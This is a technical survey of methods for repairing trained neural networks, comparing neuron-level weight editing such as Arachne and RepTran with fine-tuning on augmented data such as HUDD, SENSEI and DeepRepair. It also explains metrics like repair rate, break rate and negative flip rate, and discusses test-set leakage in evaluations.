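# Neuron-Level and Network-Level Repair of Deep Neural Networks: Weight Editing Compared with Fine-Tuning on Augmented Data

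## What it means to repair a trained neural network, and how a repair is scored

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. An automatic training procedure finds these weights from examples, but the resulting network still makes mistakes. *Repair* means changing a trained network so that it handles specified failing inputs correctly while keeping its correct behaviour.

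Developers repair a trained network in two main ways. *Neuron-level repair*, or weight editing, changes only selected weights or neurons, usually after ranking them by how responsible they seem for the failure. *Network-level repair* retrains the whole network, or trains it a little further, on data selected or generated to resemble the failures, so every weight can change. *Layer-level repair*, which changes only one or a few layers, lies in between. Most of this work comes from software engineering. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 36 methods and tested sixteen, all of them originally benchmarked on image classification.

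### Weights, loss and training

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. If $v^{(i-1)}$ is the list of outputs from one layer and $W^{(i)}$ the table of weights leading to the next, then

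$$v^{(i)} = \sigma\left(W^{(i)} v^{(i-1)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. In a classifier the last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

Training needs a *loss*, a number that grows as the answers get worse. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p_w(y \mid x)$ over the training examples, where $p_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the correct label $y$ for input $x$. *Gradient descent* computes how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on an already trained network, usually briefly and with small steps.

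### Faults in a system that nobody wrote line by line

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier with 727,626 weights, as its motivating example. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that SqueezeNet is 93.6% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but only 18% accurate on a set of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify. The network labelled one of these, a photograph of a fox squirrel, as a sea lion with 99% confidence.

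The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines a bug, as in ordinary software, as an imperfection that makes actual behaviour differ from required behaviour. The bug may lie in the data, the learning program or the underlying framework. This list omits trained weights, which are what repair changes. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) observes that a single wrong label need not indicate a bug, since no statistical model can guarantee 100% accuracy.

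Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) introduced the weight-editing method Arachne in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. They note that people commit faults in code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges without anyone putting it there, and developers expect some of it. They use the words "fault" and "repair" for convenience and leave open whether such misbehaviour is really a fault. Because nobody introduced the causes of natural failures at a known place, nobody can catalogue them. When a method identifies "faulty" weights in an ordinary trained network, researchers therefore have no list of known faults to check its results against.

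Researchers get round this by defining a fault by the network's behaviour. Sohn and colleagues count each type of confusion, such as labelling cats as dogs, as one fault. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) adds two broader types: all inputs that the network wrongly assigns to a given label, and all inputs of a given label that it fails to recognise. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) points out that, in machine learning generally, a failing input usually has many others near it that expose the same defect. A repair that corrected only one of them would be of little use, so it makes sense to treat a fault as a pattern.

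Repairing a trained model also differs from debugging the code that trained it. If the training program used an absurd learning rate, the natural remedy is to correct the program and run it again. You and colleagues exclude the tool AutoTrainer on these grounds. However, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) describes AutoTrainer as continuing to train an already trained model with corrected settings, which for the weights amounts to fine-tuning, so the distinction is blurred. Changing the weights cannot fix every failure. Sohn and colleagues, for example, do not expect Arachne to help a network whose architecture is wrong for its task.

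Ishimoto and colleagues reserve "repair" for targeted changes and treat full retraining as its complement, while You and colleagues count retraining as one kind of repair. Only the broader definition allows a comparison of how well the two approaches work.

### Choosing the weights, then changing them

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ArchRepair*, wrote down a two-step form that covers most methods in both families. Let $\phi_{(W,A)}$ be a network with weights $W$ and architecture $A$. Let $D^{\text{repair}}$ be the *repair set*, the failing and correctly handled inputs that a method may use. Then

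$$W^* = \text{Locator}\left(\phi_{(W,A)},\, D^{\text{repair}}\right)$$

$$\hat{W}^* = \underset{W^*}{\arg\min}\; J\left(\phi_{(W^*,A)},\, D^{\text{repair}}\right)$$

The locator picks a subset $W^*$ of the weights. An optimiser then searches for new values $\hat{W}^*$ that minimise an objective $J$ on the repair set, while all other weights keep their old values.

Set $W^* = W$, take the ordinary training loss as $J$, fill the repair set with failures and altered copies of them, and the result is network-level repair. Arachne fits the same two lines. Its locator picks weights with a strong influence on the failing outputs, and its objective rewards corrected failures and preserved successes. (That objective is a score to maximise, so $J$ is its negative.)

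The levels of repair differ in which weights $W^*$ contains. At the neuron level, it holds the weights of one neuron or scattered individual weights. At the layer level, it holds the weights of one layer. At the block level, it holds those of a *block*, a group of consecutive layers that modern designs repeat as a unit. At the network level, it holds all the network's weights. Qi and colleagues compared all four levels, using gradient descent for each. The subsets can differ in size by many orders of magnitude. In the Vision Transformer that Ishimoto and colleagues repaired, an image classifier, a single feed-forward module holds about 4.7 million weights. Arachne, adapted to that module, changed 11 of them on average. Ishimoto and colleagues' own method, RepTran, changed 472.

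Some methods fit this form only loosely. ArchRepair changes the architecture $A$ of a block as well as its weights. REASSURE, a method in You and colleagues' study, attaches small patch networks that act on the regions around failing inputs. IDNN holds the outputs of suspect neurons constant and leaves their weights unchanged, according to *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026). Sotoudeh and Thakur instead minimise the size of the change to one layer, under the hard constraint that the repaired network gets every input in the repair set right.

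### Three choices that comparisons tend to mix

When a paper reports that weight editing beat fine-tuning, or the reverse, the two methods usually differed in more than the number of weights they changed. They may also have found the new values differently. A *search* tries candidate values and keeps the better ones. A *solver* treats the repair as a system of constraints. A *closed formula* gives the new weights directly, as in MEMIT, a language-model editor that *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) tested. The remaining option is gradient descent. The methods may also have used different data. Five examples show how freely these choices combine.

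| Method | Weights open to change | How it finds new values | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | A few located weights, originally in the last layer | Search | Failing inputs plus a sample of correct ones |
| I-REPAIR | Located weights | Gradient descent | A limited sample, without the original training set |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur's point repair | One layer | Linear-programming solver | Chosen inputs with their required outputs |
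| MEMIT | Specific layers | Closed formula | The facts to change |
| DeepRepair | All | Gradient descent | Generated images in the style of the failures |

The names of the repair families can mislead. You and colleagues class I-REPAIR as neuron-level repair, yet it updates its chosen weights by the same gradient method as fine-tuning. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) presents a framework, BIRDNN, that has a retraining version and a fine-tuning version. You and colleagues class the retraining version as network-level repair and the fine-tuning version as neuron-level repair, so "fine-tuning" here refers to a weight edit, although it is usually the name for the alternative to weight editing.

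Few experiments vary one choice at a time. Ishimoto and colleagues come close in their tests of PRoViT, an existing repair method for Vision Transformers. They ran its variants on the same module with the same repair sets, so that only the way of finding new weight values differed. One variant fine-tuned the module until it classified every failing image in the repair set correctly. On average, this variant broke 20% more correct outputs than RepTran. Over half of that increase came from one of the 18 benchmarks, where breakage more than tripled. Another variant made one fine-tuning pass, then used a linear program for the rest of the repair, and broke 20% fewer correct outputs than RepTran. Both variants could change the same weights, so localisation cannot explain the gap between them.

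Comparing repair methods on the same data is fair in one sense, but it can also put network-level repair at a disadvantage. Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne and a retraining baseline the same five failing and 200 correct inputs. Network-level repair normally uses far more data, and the main argument for its effectiveness depends on having that data.

### Repair rate, break rate and negative flip rate

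Take a test set of $N$ inputs. Let $f$ be the network before repair and $f'$ the network after it. Let $C$ be the inputs that $f$ got right, and $E$ the inputs that $f$ got wrong and that the repair targets. Then

$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in E : f'(x) = y\}|}{|E|}$$

$$\text{break rate} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in C : f'(x) \neq y\}|}{|C|}$$

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in C : f'(x) \neq y\}|}{N}$$

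Break rate and negative flip rate count the same broken outputs, but break rate divides by the number of inputs the original network got right, while negative flip rate divides by the number of all inputs. The negative flip rate therefore equals the break rate times the original accuracy.

The totals matter more than they seem to. Suppose a network gets 9,000 of 10,000 inputs right, and a repair fixes 15% of the errors while breaking 2% of the correct outputs. On paper, 15% against 2% looks like a good trade. But 15% of 1,000 errors is 150 fixes, and 2% of 9,000 correct outputs is 180 breaks. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89.7%, and the negative flip rate is 1.8%. In general, if the original accuracy is $a$, the repair rate $r$ and the break rate $b$, and the repair targets every error, the new accuracy is

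$$a' = a + r(1-a) - b\,a$$

so accuracy rises only when $r/b$ exceeds $a/(1-a)$. For a network at 90% the repair rate must be more than nine times the break rate. At 99% it must be more than 99 times. The better the network already is, the less breakage a repair can afford.

RepTran's best result shows the same arithmetic on a real network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reached a repair rate of 95.2% with a break rate of 0.9%. The repair targeted the network's most frequent confusion between two classes, which accounted for 21 errors in the test set, and fixed 20 of them. The network had been right on about 9,118 test images, so a 0.9% break rate means roughly 82 new errors. Whether overall accuracy rose or fell depends on how many of the other 861 errors the repair also fixed, which neither rate measures. A developer might still accept 82 scattered new errors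 to remove one dangerous confusion, but could not see this trade-off from the percentages alone.

Accuracy alone also hides breakage. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative flip rate to study what happens when a new model replaces an old one. The paper compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would leave accuracy unchanged but turn about 5.2% of all outputs from correct to wrong.

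Since a model with few errors can have only few negative flips, Yan and colleagues also define a relative version:

$$\text{relative NFR} = \frac{\text{NFR}}{(1 - \text{ER}_{\text{old}}) \times \text{ER}_{\text{new}}}$$

Here NFR is the negative flip rate and ER is the error rate. The denominator is the negative flip rate expected if the new model's errors were independent of the old model's. The repair in the worked example scores $0.018 / (0.9 \times 0.103)$, or about 19%. In one of Yan and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a classifier retrained without special precautions scored about 30% against its predecessor.

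Scores with the same name do not always have the same denominator. You et al. give a repair-rate formula that divides by all $N$ test inputs, but their results must divide by the number of inputs the network got wrong before repair, because they report a repair rate above 70% on a digit classifier that was wrong on only 2.1% of its inputs.

### Locality and generalisation

Research on language models uses a partly different vocabulary. *Locality* is the share of unrelated inputs, $O$, on which the output stays the same, and *generalisation* is the share of unseen inputs with the same kind of failure, $G$, that the repaired network gets right. In the notation above, the formulas in *MindBridge* (2025), a paper on editing language models, become

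$$\text{locality} = \frac{|\{x \in O : f'(x) = f(x)\}|}{|O|}$$

$$\text{generalisation} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in G : f'(x) = y\}|}{|G|}$$

*SAKE* (2025), which applies locality metrics to models that process sound, stresses that locality measures preserved behaviour, not accuracy. An unrelated answer that was wrong and stays wrong in the same way counts as a success, and a wrong answer that becomes right counts as a failure. High locality therefore limits the break rate on the inputs tested, but low locality does not necessarily mean that the repair broke many correct answers.

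The meaning of "the same kind of failure" also varies by task. For an edited fact, $G$ usually contains rephrasings of one prompt. For an image classifier, it contains new images that the classifier confuses in the same way, which are more varied. The rule for marking an answer correct can also change how methods rank. Pohl and colleagues tested four editing methods on one dataset of altered facts, using GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. MEMIT ranked first, at 86.6%, when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, but last, at 31.2%, when each word fragment of the new answer had to be the model's top choice.

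### Why the test set must be separate

Sohn and colleagues computed repair and break rates on the same inputs their search had used to decide which weight values to keep. A break rate of zero on 200 of those inputs is therefore weak evidence about the thousands of others, and they sensibly reported overall accuracy as well. Correcting the repair set is also easy. The fine-tuning variant of PRoViT reached 100% on its failing images by design, and each benchmark had at most 56 of them. Testing on unseen inputs is the only way to tell whether the repair removed the fault or the network merely memorised the corrections.

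A subtler leak occurs when researchers produce several repaired networks and keep the one that scores best on the test set. You et al. found that some earlier studies used test data for the repair and some used it to choose among repaired networks. They split CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, into 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for choosing among repaired versions, 5,000 for the repair and 5,000 for the final score.

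A repair rate can be imprecise even when the test images are kept separate, because it may rest on few errors. Ishimoto and colleagues kept their test images strictly separate, but each of their 18 benchmarks contains only 8 to 42 targeted test errors. With 8 errors, repairing one more or one fewer image changes the repair rate by 12.5 percentage points.

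## Network-level repair: retraining and fine-tuning on augmented data

Network-level repair treats a failure as a gap in the training data. Developers fill the gap with new examples, without having to find which weights caused the failure. Ren, Yu and colleagues count this as an advantage in *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing* (2020). They argue that in a modern network with many cross-connections, a faulty weight's influence spreads so easily that tracing a failure back to it is futile.

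### From a set of failures to a repaired network

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, applied the full procedure to networks for cars. One was under development at IEE, a supplier of in-car sensors. It classifies images of a driver's eye into eight gaze directions. Its training set contained 61,063 simulated images.

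The first step is to collect failures. The gaze network was right on 95.95% of 132,630 test images, which left 5,371 errors. Developers often have far fewer failures. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) calls a repair method *efficient* if it can fix a type of failure from a small number of examples.

The second step is to infer what the failures have in common. For each failing image, Fahmy and colleagues' tool, HUDD, computes a *heatmap* of an internal layer, a table showing how much each neuron contributed to the wrong answer. HUDD starts from the score of the label the network chose and works backwards, dividing each neuron's contribution among the neurons that feed it. It then clusters images with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that they failed for the same reason.

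HUDD found 16 clusters for the gaze network. In some, the pupil was barely visible, and in others, the gaze angle was close to the boundary between two directions. In one, the eye looked straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no label. Engineers have to add the missing label because more data cannot repair that fault. Since the images came from a simulator, Fahmy and colleagues could compare the clusters with the simulator's settings. In 87% of the gaze clusters, and 57% of those for a second network that detects closed eyes, the images shared a setting that plausibly explained the errors.

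The third step is to find or make similar examples. HUDD searches a pool of new, unlabelled images for those whose heatmaps lie closest to each cluster. The number it takes for cluster $i$ is

$$U_i = 0.3 \times N_{\text{test}} \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \frac{|C_i|}{|C|}$$

where $N_{\text{test}}$ is the number of test images, $|C_i|$ the size of the cluster and $|C|$ the total number of failures. The factor 0.3 reflects how many images the engineers can afford to label. For the gaze network, the formula selected 1,615 images from a pool of 72,500.

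The developers then mix the new examples with the original data and resume training from the existing weights. HUDD first duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes of failure also influence the training. This increased the 1,615 new images to 4,192, which were added to the original 61,063.

Finally, developers must decide when to stop training, because a network trained for too long can memorise its examples. They therefore track the loss on validation data, which they keep out of training. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepRepair*, stopped once this loss had gone ten epochs (passes through the training data) without falling. Ren and colleagues instead kept the version that scored best on the test set, which makes their reported scores somewhat optimistic.

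HUDD raised the gaze network's accuracy from 95.95% to 96.23%, while two baselines that used the same number of new images without HUDD's selection lowered it slightly. On five other networks, HUDD raised accuracy by 6 to 30 percentage points, but the better baseline came within 0.3 to 2.1 points of it each time, so most of the benefit came from having new data. On a network that recognises traffic signs, for instance, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 93.0% with HUDD and to 92.7% with the better baseline. The test set also gave HUDD a small advantage, because Fahmy and colleagues scored the repaired networks on the same images whose errors had guided the selection.

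### Balancing new behaviour against old

When developers train on old and new data together, they minimise a combined loss:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{old}}(w) + \lambda\, L_{\text{new}}(w)$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}$ is the average loss on the original data, $L_{\text{new}}$ is the average loss on the new examples, and $\lambda$ is the *mixing weight*. Many failures may remain if $\lambda$ is small, while a very large $\lambda$ makes the result approach that of fine-tuning on the failures alone.

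Pooling the two datasets also implicitly sets a mixing weight. The average loss over the pool corresponds to a $\lambda$ equal to the number of new examples divided by the number of old ones. For the gaze network, this would have been about 0.03 with the 1,615 selected images alone. HUDD's duplicates raised it to about 0.07.

The *learning rate*, $\eta$, sets the size of each training step. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, one step changes the weights from $w$ to $w - \eta g$. A high rate fixes the failures in fewer steps but moves the weights further from values that worked on the old data.

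#### Why new training damages old behaviour

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network learns new ones. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many inputs. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues point out in *Editable Neural Networks* (2020) that a single prediction in most networks depends on all the weights, so changing one answer can disturb others.

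A short calculation shows where the damage comes from. Suppose a developer fine-tunes on the new examples alone. One step then changes the old loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{new}}$$

where $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the gradients of the two losses. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the old loss, or how steeply it rises as the weights move away in each direction. Once the original training has converged, $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero and the first term nearly vanishes. The second term is usually positive and grows with the square of the distance moved. The first few small steps therefore do little harm, but the harm accelerates as the weights drift.

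A lower learning rate helps mainly because training can stop closer to the point where the fix first works. Sinitsin and colleagues corrected single translations in a German–English network that they had prepared for such corrections. They measured quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations. At a learning rate of 0.001, each correction took 3.1 steps on average and lowered BLEU across the test set by 0.35 points. At 0.0003, it took 5.5 steps and lowered BLEU by 0.17 points. Multiplying rate by steps suggests that the weights moved roughly half as far at the lower rate.

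#### Replay and penalties

The most direct protection against forgetting is *replay*, also called rehearsal, which means training on old examples alongside the new ones. As soon as the loss on the old examples starts to rise, its gradient pushes the weights back. HUDD keeps the entire original training set for this reason. *DeepPatch* reports that networks retrained only on corrupted images usually did better than the original on corrupted images and worse on clean ones. It therefore keeps both networks and adds a classifier that sends each incoming image to one of them.

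The original training data can also improve the repair itself. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a WideResNet, a common image classifier, on 1,000 failing images and measured the repair rate on other failures of the same kind. Fine-tuning on the failures alone repaired 13.7%, and adding the 50,000 original training images raised this to 15.4%. A network can easily memorise a small set of failures, but memorising helps less in training when the original images are included. Ren and colleagues did not report how many previously correct answers each version got wrong.

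Replay requires the original data, which a developer may no longer have. An alternative, *elastic weight consolidation*, penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\mu}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

In this formula, $w_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ is an estimate of its importance, and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. The importance scores act as a simplified version of the curvature matrix $H$. Developers can compute them once, while they still have the old data.

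Sinitsin and colleagues tested this penalty on ResNet-18, another image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They used gradient descent to change the network's answer for one image at a time, updating only one section of the network. Each change shifted the test error by an average of 5.3 percentage points without the penalty and 1.9 points with it. A better optimiser, RMSProp, reduced the shift to 1.8 points without the penalty and 1.2 with it, although about 2% of the changes then failed. Because these figures are changes in total error, they may understate the number of broken answers.

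### Making examples from data already at hand

HUDD requires new images. When developers have none, they can alter existing images, provided the correct label stays the same. The difficulty is choosing alterations that expose the network's weakness.

#### Searching for the worst variant

Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a traffic sign that a network recognises until someone rotates the image by one degree. Their method, SENSEI, trains on the variant of each image that the network currently handles worst:

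$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner part searches an allowed set $S$ for the alteration $\delta$ that gives the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Gradient descent is poor at finding the worst rotation or shift because the loss has many separate peaks, so SENSEI uses a genetic search instead.

For each training image, SENSEI keeps a small population of transformation combinations, such as "rotate by one degree and shift by two pixels". In every epoch it creates new combinations by joining parts of two existing ones or changing one setting at random. It applies them to the original image, trains on the variant with the highest loss and carries the best combinations over to the next epoch. The search therefore needs little computation per epoch and adapts as the network's weaknesses change.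 An optional module reduced training time by 25% on average by skipping images that the network already handled reliably.

Gao and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers and counted an image as correct only if the network gave the right answer on every variant tried. When variants could be rotated, shifted and sheared, networks with ordinary training scored 4.8% on average, though they were about 92% accurate on unaltered images. Training on random variants raised the score to 65.8%, training on the worst of ten random variants raised it to 75.3%, and SENSEI raised it to 79.9%.

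SENSEI works during the original training, so it prevents failures more than it repairs them. Gao and colleagues also tested a repair version, in which they took trained networks, generated the same number of variants, added the worst ones to the training data and trained for five more epochs. This reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, against 70.7% for SENSEI, and 78.3% on traffic signs, against 88.2%. Two likely reasons are that the added examples stayed fixed while the network's weaknesses changed, and that five extra epochs gave the networks little time to learn from those examples.

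#### Fitting the alterations to a few failures

SENSEI looks for any weakness, whether or not it has caused trouble in use. *FSGMix*, Ren and colleagues' method, uses observed failures to decide how to alter the training images. It builds on AugMix, a general augmentation method that applies random chains of simple alterations to an image and blends the results. Both methods make two altered copies, $x'$ and $x''$, of each training image $x$ and minimise

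$$J\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \text{JS}\big(f(x),\, f(x'),\, f(x'')\big)$$

where $f$ gives the network's label probabilities and $J$ is the cross-entropy loss. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the three sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. In this loss, $\lambda$ controls how strongly the network must treat altered and unaltered images alike.

AugMix draws its blending weights from a fixed random distribution, whereas FSGMix learns the distribution from the images the network misclassifies. For each of these images, FSGMix uses gradient descent to find a blend of alterations that lets the unrepaired network classify it correctly. It then fits a probability distribution to these blends and draws from it when altering training images. For example, if adjusting the contrast makes many of the misclassified images recognisable, contrast adjustments will play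 a larger part in the retraining.

In Ren and colleagues' test with 1,000 failures and no original data, AugMix repaired 22.3% of unseen failures and FSGMix repaired 26.9%. With the original training images included, they repaired 26.3% and 27.2%. Learning from the failures helped mainly when little other data was available.

#### Copying the look of the failures

Unlike FSGMix, which can only combine programmed alterations, *DeepRepair*, from Yu and colleagues, can imitate a corruption that nobody has programmed. It uses *style transfer*, which redraws one image in the visual style of another. Given a photograph that the network misclassified because of fog, it produces foggy versions of ordinary training images. Each training image keeps its content, so its label remains valid.

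Style transfer is slow, and many failures look alike. DeepRepair therefore sorts the failures into five clusters and favours images near the centre of a cluster as style references. It may then apply one or two ordinary augmentations, such as rotation, and blend the result with others as AugMix does. Some training images receive only ordinary augmentations, so that the network does not overfit to the collected failures. DeepRepair uses the same loss as AugMix.

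#### Choosing which new images to label

In many applications, new data is plentiful but expensive to label. *HybridRepair* (2022) uses a large set of unlabelled images from the field. People label a few images in each region where the network fails, and the method copies those labels to neighbouring images. It also applies *semi-supervised learning*, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together, but uses only selected unlabelled images because field data may differ from the original training data. HybridRepair requires less labour than HUDD, in which people label every selected image. However, nobody checks some of HybridRepair's labels, so its success depends on neighbouring images belonging to the same class.

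### DeepRepair on fifteen kinds of corruption

Yu and colleagues ran one of the broader comparisons of these augmentation strategies. They trained three image classifiers (AllConvNet, DenseNet and WideResNet) on CIFAR-10 and applied 15 corruptions to the test images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The loss of accuracy varied greatly between corruptions. AllConvNet fell from about 93% on clean images to about 80% with JPEG compression and 43% with Gaussian noise.

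For each network and corruption, they collected the misclassified images, gave 1,000 to the repair methods and tested on the rest. The original network was wrong on all of these test images, so accuracy on them is a repair rate. Averages over the corruption types show how DeepRepair compared with AugMix:

| Network | DeepRepair | AugMix | Corruptions on which AugMix did better |
|---|---|---|---|
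| AllConvNet | 55.2% | 38.6% | None |
| DenseNet | 63.7% | 56.9% | Pixelation only |
| WideResNet (without zoom and snow) | 68.9% | 68.9% | 8 of 13 |

DeepRepair clearly led on AllConvNet but not on WideResNet, where AugMix repaired 69.7% of the contrast failures against DeepRepair's 64.5%, and 79.4% of the defocus-blur failures against 75.0%. DeepRepair still did better on some other failures, such as fog, with 67.1% against 62.1%. Yu and colleagues conclude that AugMix suits more elaborate architectures, while DeepRepair works consistently on all three networks. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that general augmentation can match augmentation aimed at specific failures.

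The other baselines offer little information because they scored close to chance. On WideResNet, SENSEI averaged about 11% and a method labelled Few-Shot, apparently FSGMix, averaged about 12%, while guessing among ten labels would score about 10%. SENSEI's low score is unsurprising, since its alterations, such as rotation and brightness, were not meant to imitate noise or blur. Claims that DeepRepair beat SENSEI by more than 500% on some corruptions are correct but mean little when SENSEI's average was so near chance.

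DeepRepair did better with the clustering step than with randomly chosen style references in 33 of the 45 combinations of network and corruption. Most differences were small, but on WideResNet's shot-noise failures, clustering raised the repair rate from 50.8% to 69.4%.

The repairs appeared to have mild side effects. The repaired networks kept their accuracy on clean images, and DenseNet and WideResNet improved. Repairing AllConvNet for one corruption also raised its accuracy on the others. The network evidently became more tolerant of corrupted images in general, which may be why AugMix could compete without imitating any particular failure. However, Yu and colleagues measured total accuracy and did not count the previously correct answers that each repair made wrong.

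DeepRepair and FSGMix are among the studies that You and colleagues criticise for their use of test data. In the DeepRepair experiment, the 1,000 failures used for repair were corrupted test images. Because each photograph appeared at five levels of corruption, one version could be in the repair set and another in the test set. This overlap probably did not help DeepRepair, which took only the visual style from the failures. AugMix trained on the failures directly, so its scores may be slightly too high.

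The results of this 2020 comparison can help a developer choose an augmentation strategy for small images. Every method in it changed the training data, so the results can't be used to compare any of these strategies with weight editing.

### Changing the training process

Two methods that You and colleagues class as network-level repair change how the network learns from the data but leave the data largely unchanged.

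#### Apricot: guidance from submodels

*Apricot* (Zhang and Chan, 2019) builds on the observation that a network trained on part of the data may correctly handle an example that one trained on all of it gets wrong. Apricot trains a set of submodels, each of which starts as a copy of the same partly trained network and is trained on a random subset of the original training data, then briefly on all of it. The shared starting point matters because networks trained separately can store the same feature in different neurons, which would make the average of their weights meaningless.

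For each training example that the full network misclassifies, Apricot sorts the submodels into those that get it right and those that get it wrong. Let $W$ be the weights of one layer in the full network, $A$ the average weights of that layer in the successful submodels, and $B$ the average in the unsuccessful ones. Apricot has three possible updates:

$$W + \alpha A \qquad\quad W + \alpha A - \beta B \qquad\quad W - \beta B$$

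The small constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the size of the adjustment. The first update moves the weights toward the successful submodels, the second moves them both toward the successful submodels and away from the unsuccessful ones, and the third only moves them away from the unsuccessful ones. Apricot then trains the adjusted network on the full training set and moves to the next failure. The method needs no new data, but it requires training many extra networks.

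Apricot raised accuracy on five networks by 0.35% to 2.81%, with an average of 1.45%. None of the three updates was best in every case, so Zhang and Chan (2021), in *Plum*, built a tool that tries all three, plus a fourth of their own, and ranks them. They say earlier work tended to choose its final network by test accuracy and ignore whether validation accuracy agreed. Plum ranks the updates using both, but then picks the network with the highest test accuracy from the top-ranked update, so its final scores still benefit from the test set.

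#### Editable Training: preparing for later corrections

*Editable Training*, from Sinitsin and colleagues, prepares a network so that developers can correct future mistakes quickly and with little damage. It adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{base}}(w) + c_{\text{edit}}\, L_{\text{edit}}(w) + c_{\text{loc}}\, L_{\text{loc}}(w)$$

Training repeatedly simulates a correction. Each time, it picks an image and a random label, then takes up to ten gradient steps to make the network give that label. $L_{\text{edit}}$ is positive if the network still gives another answer after those steps. $L_{\text{loc}}$ measures how much the simulated correction changed the network's outputs on other images. Training then adjusts the weights from before the correction so that the next correction will work better and change other outputs less. The constants $c_{\text{edit}}$ and $c_{\text{loc}}$ set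 the importance of these goals relative to ordinary accuracy.

In the CIFAR-10 test with ResNet-18, correcting one image in an ordinary network shifted the test error by 1.77 percentage points with the best optimiser and layers. Editable Training with $c_{\text{loc}} = 0.01$ reduced this shift to 0.86 points and left the network's initial error rate at 6.3%. Raising $c_{\text{loc}}$ to 0.1 reduced the shift to 0.65 points but increased the initial error rate to 7.2%. Training also took about 2.5 times as long.

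For networks that are already trained, Sinitsin and colleagues used a fine-tuning version whose base loss penalises differences between the new outputs and those of the original network. This protects old behaviour directly instead of through the weights. They tested it on 1,000 photographs that are especially hard for ImageNet classifiers. Correcting one photograph shifted the error on ordinary images by 4.5 percentage points in the original network and by 0.15 points in the best fine-tuned one. The output penalty alone, without any rehearsed corrections, reduced the shift to 1.6 points.

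*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) notes that Editable Training changes the network's own weights during preparation, so the prepared network may give different answers from the original even before anyone makes a correction. Limiting the difference requires keeping a copy of the original network in memory during training, which takes a lot of memory for very large models.

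## Neuron-level repair: finding faulty weights and changing them

Neuron-level repair assumes that a few weights contribute much more to a failure than the rest. If so, a developer can correct the failure by changing only those weights, without collecting new training data. Most methods therefore start with *fault localisation*, which identifies the weights to change.

Arachne is the clearest example, and several later methods build on it. Sohn and colleagues borrowed the approach from tools that repair ordinary programs. These tools use failing and passing tests to find suspicious lines of code, generate many candidate patches and keep those that pass the most tests. Arachne repairs weights instead of code and uses labelled inputs as tests. A patch is a list of new values for the chosen weights.

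### How Arachne chooses the weights

The first version of Arachne considered only the weights leading into the final layer. A change nearer the input passes through every later layer, so Sohn and colleagues expected it to disturb more outputs.

Arachne gives each weight two scores, computed on the failing inputs. Let $w_{i,j}$ be the weight from neuron $i$ in the second-to-last layer to label $j$, let $o_i$ be the neuron's output and let $o_j$ be the label's score. The *gradient loss* measures how strongly a tiny change in the weight would change the loss $L$:

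$$\text{gradient loss} = o_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_j}$$

The *forward impact* is $o_i w_{i,j}$, the amount the weight currently adds to the label's score. A weight close to zero may have a large gradient loss but contribute almost nothing to the wrong answer.

Arachne first keeps the weights with the largest gradient loss, 20 for each failing input. From these it takes the *Pareto front*, the weights that no other weight beats on both scores. With five failing inputs of one kind, the front contained about five weights on average.

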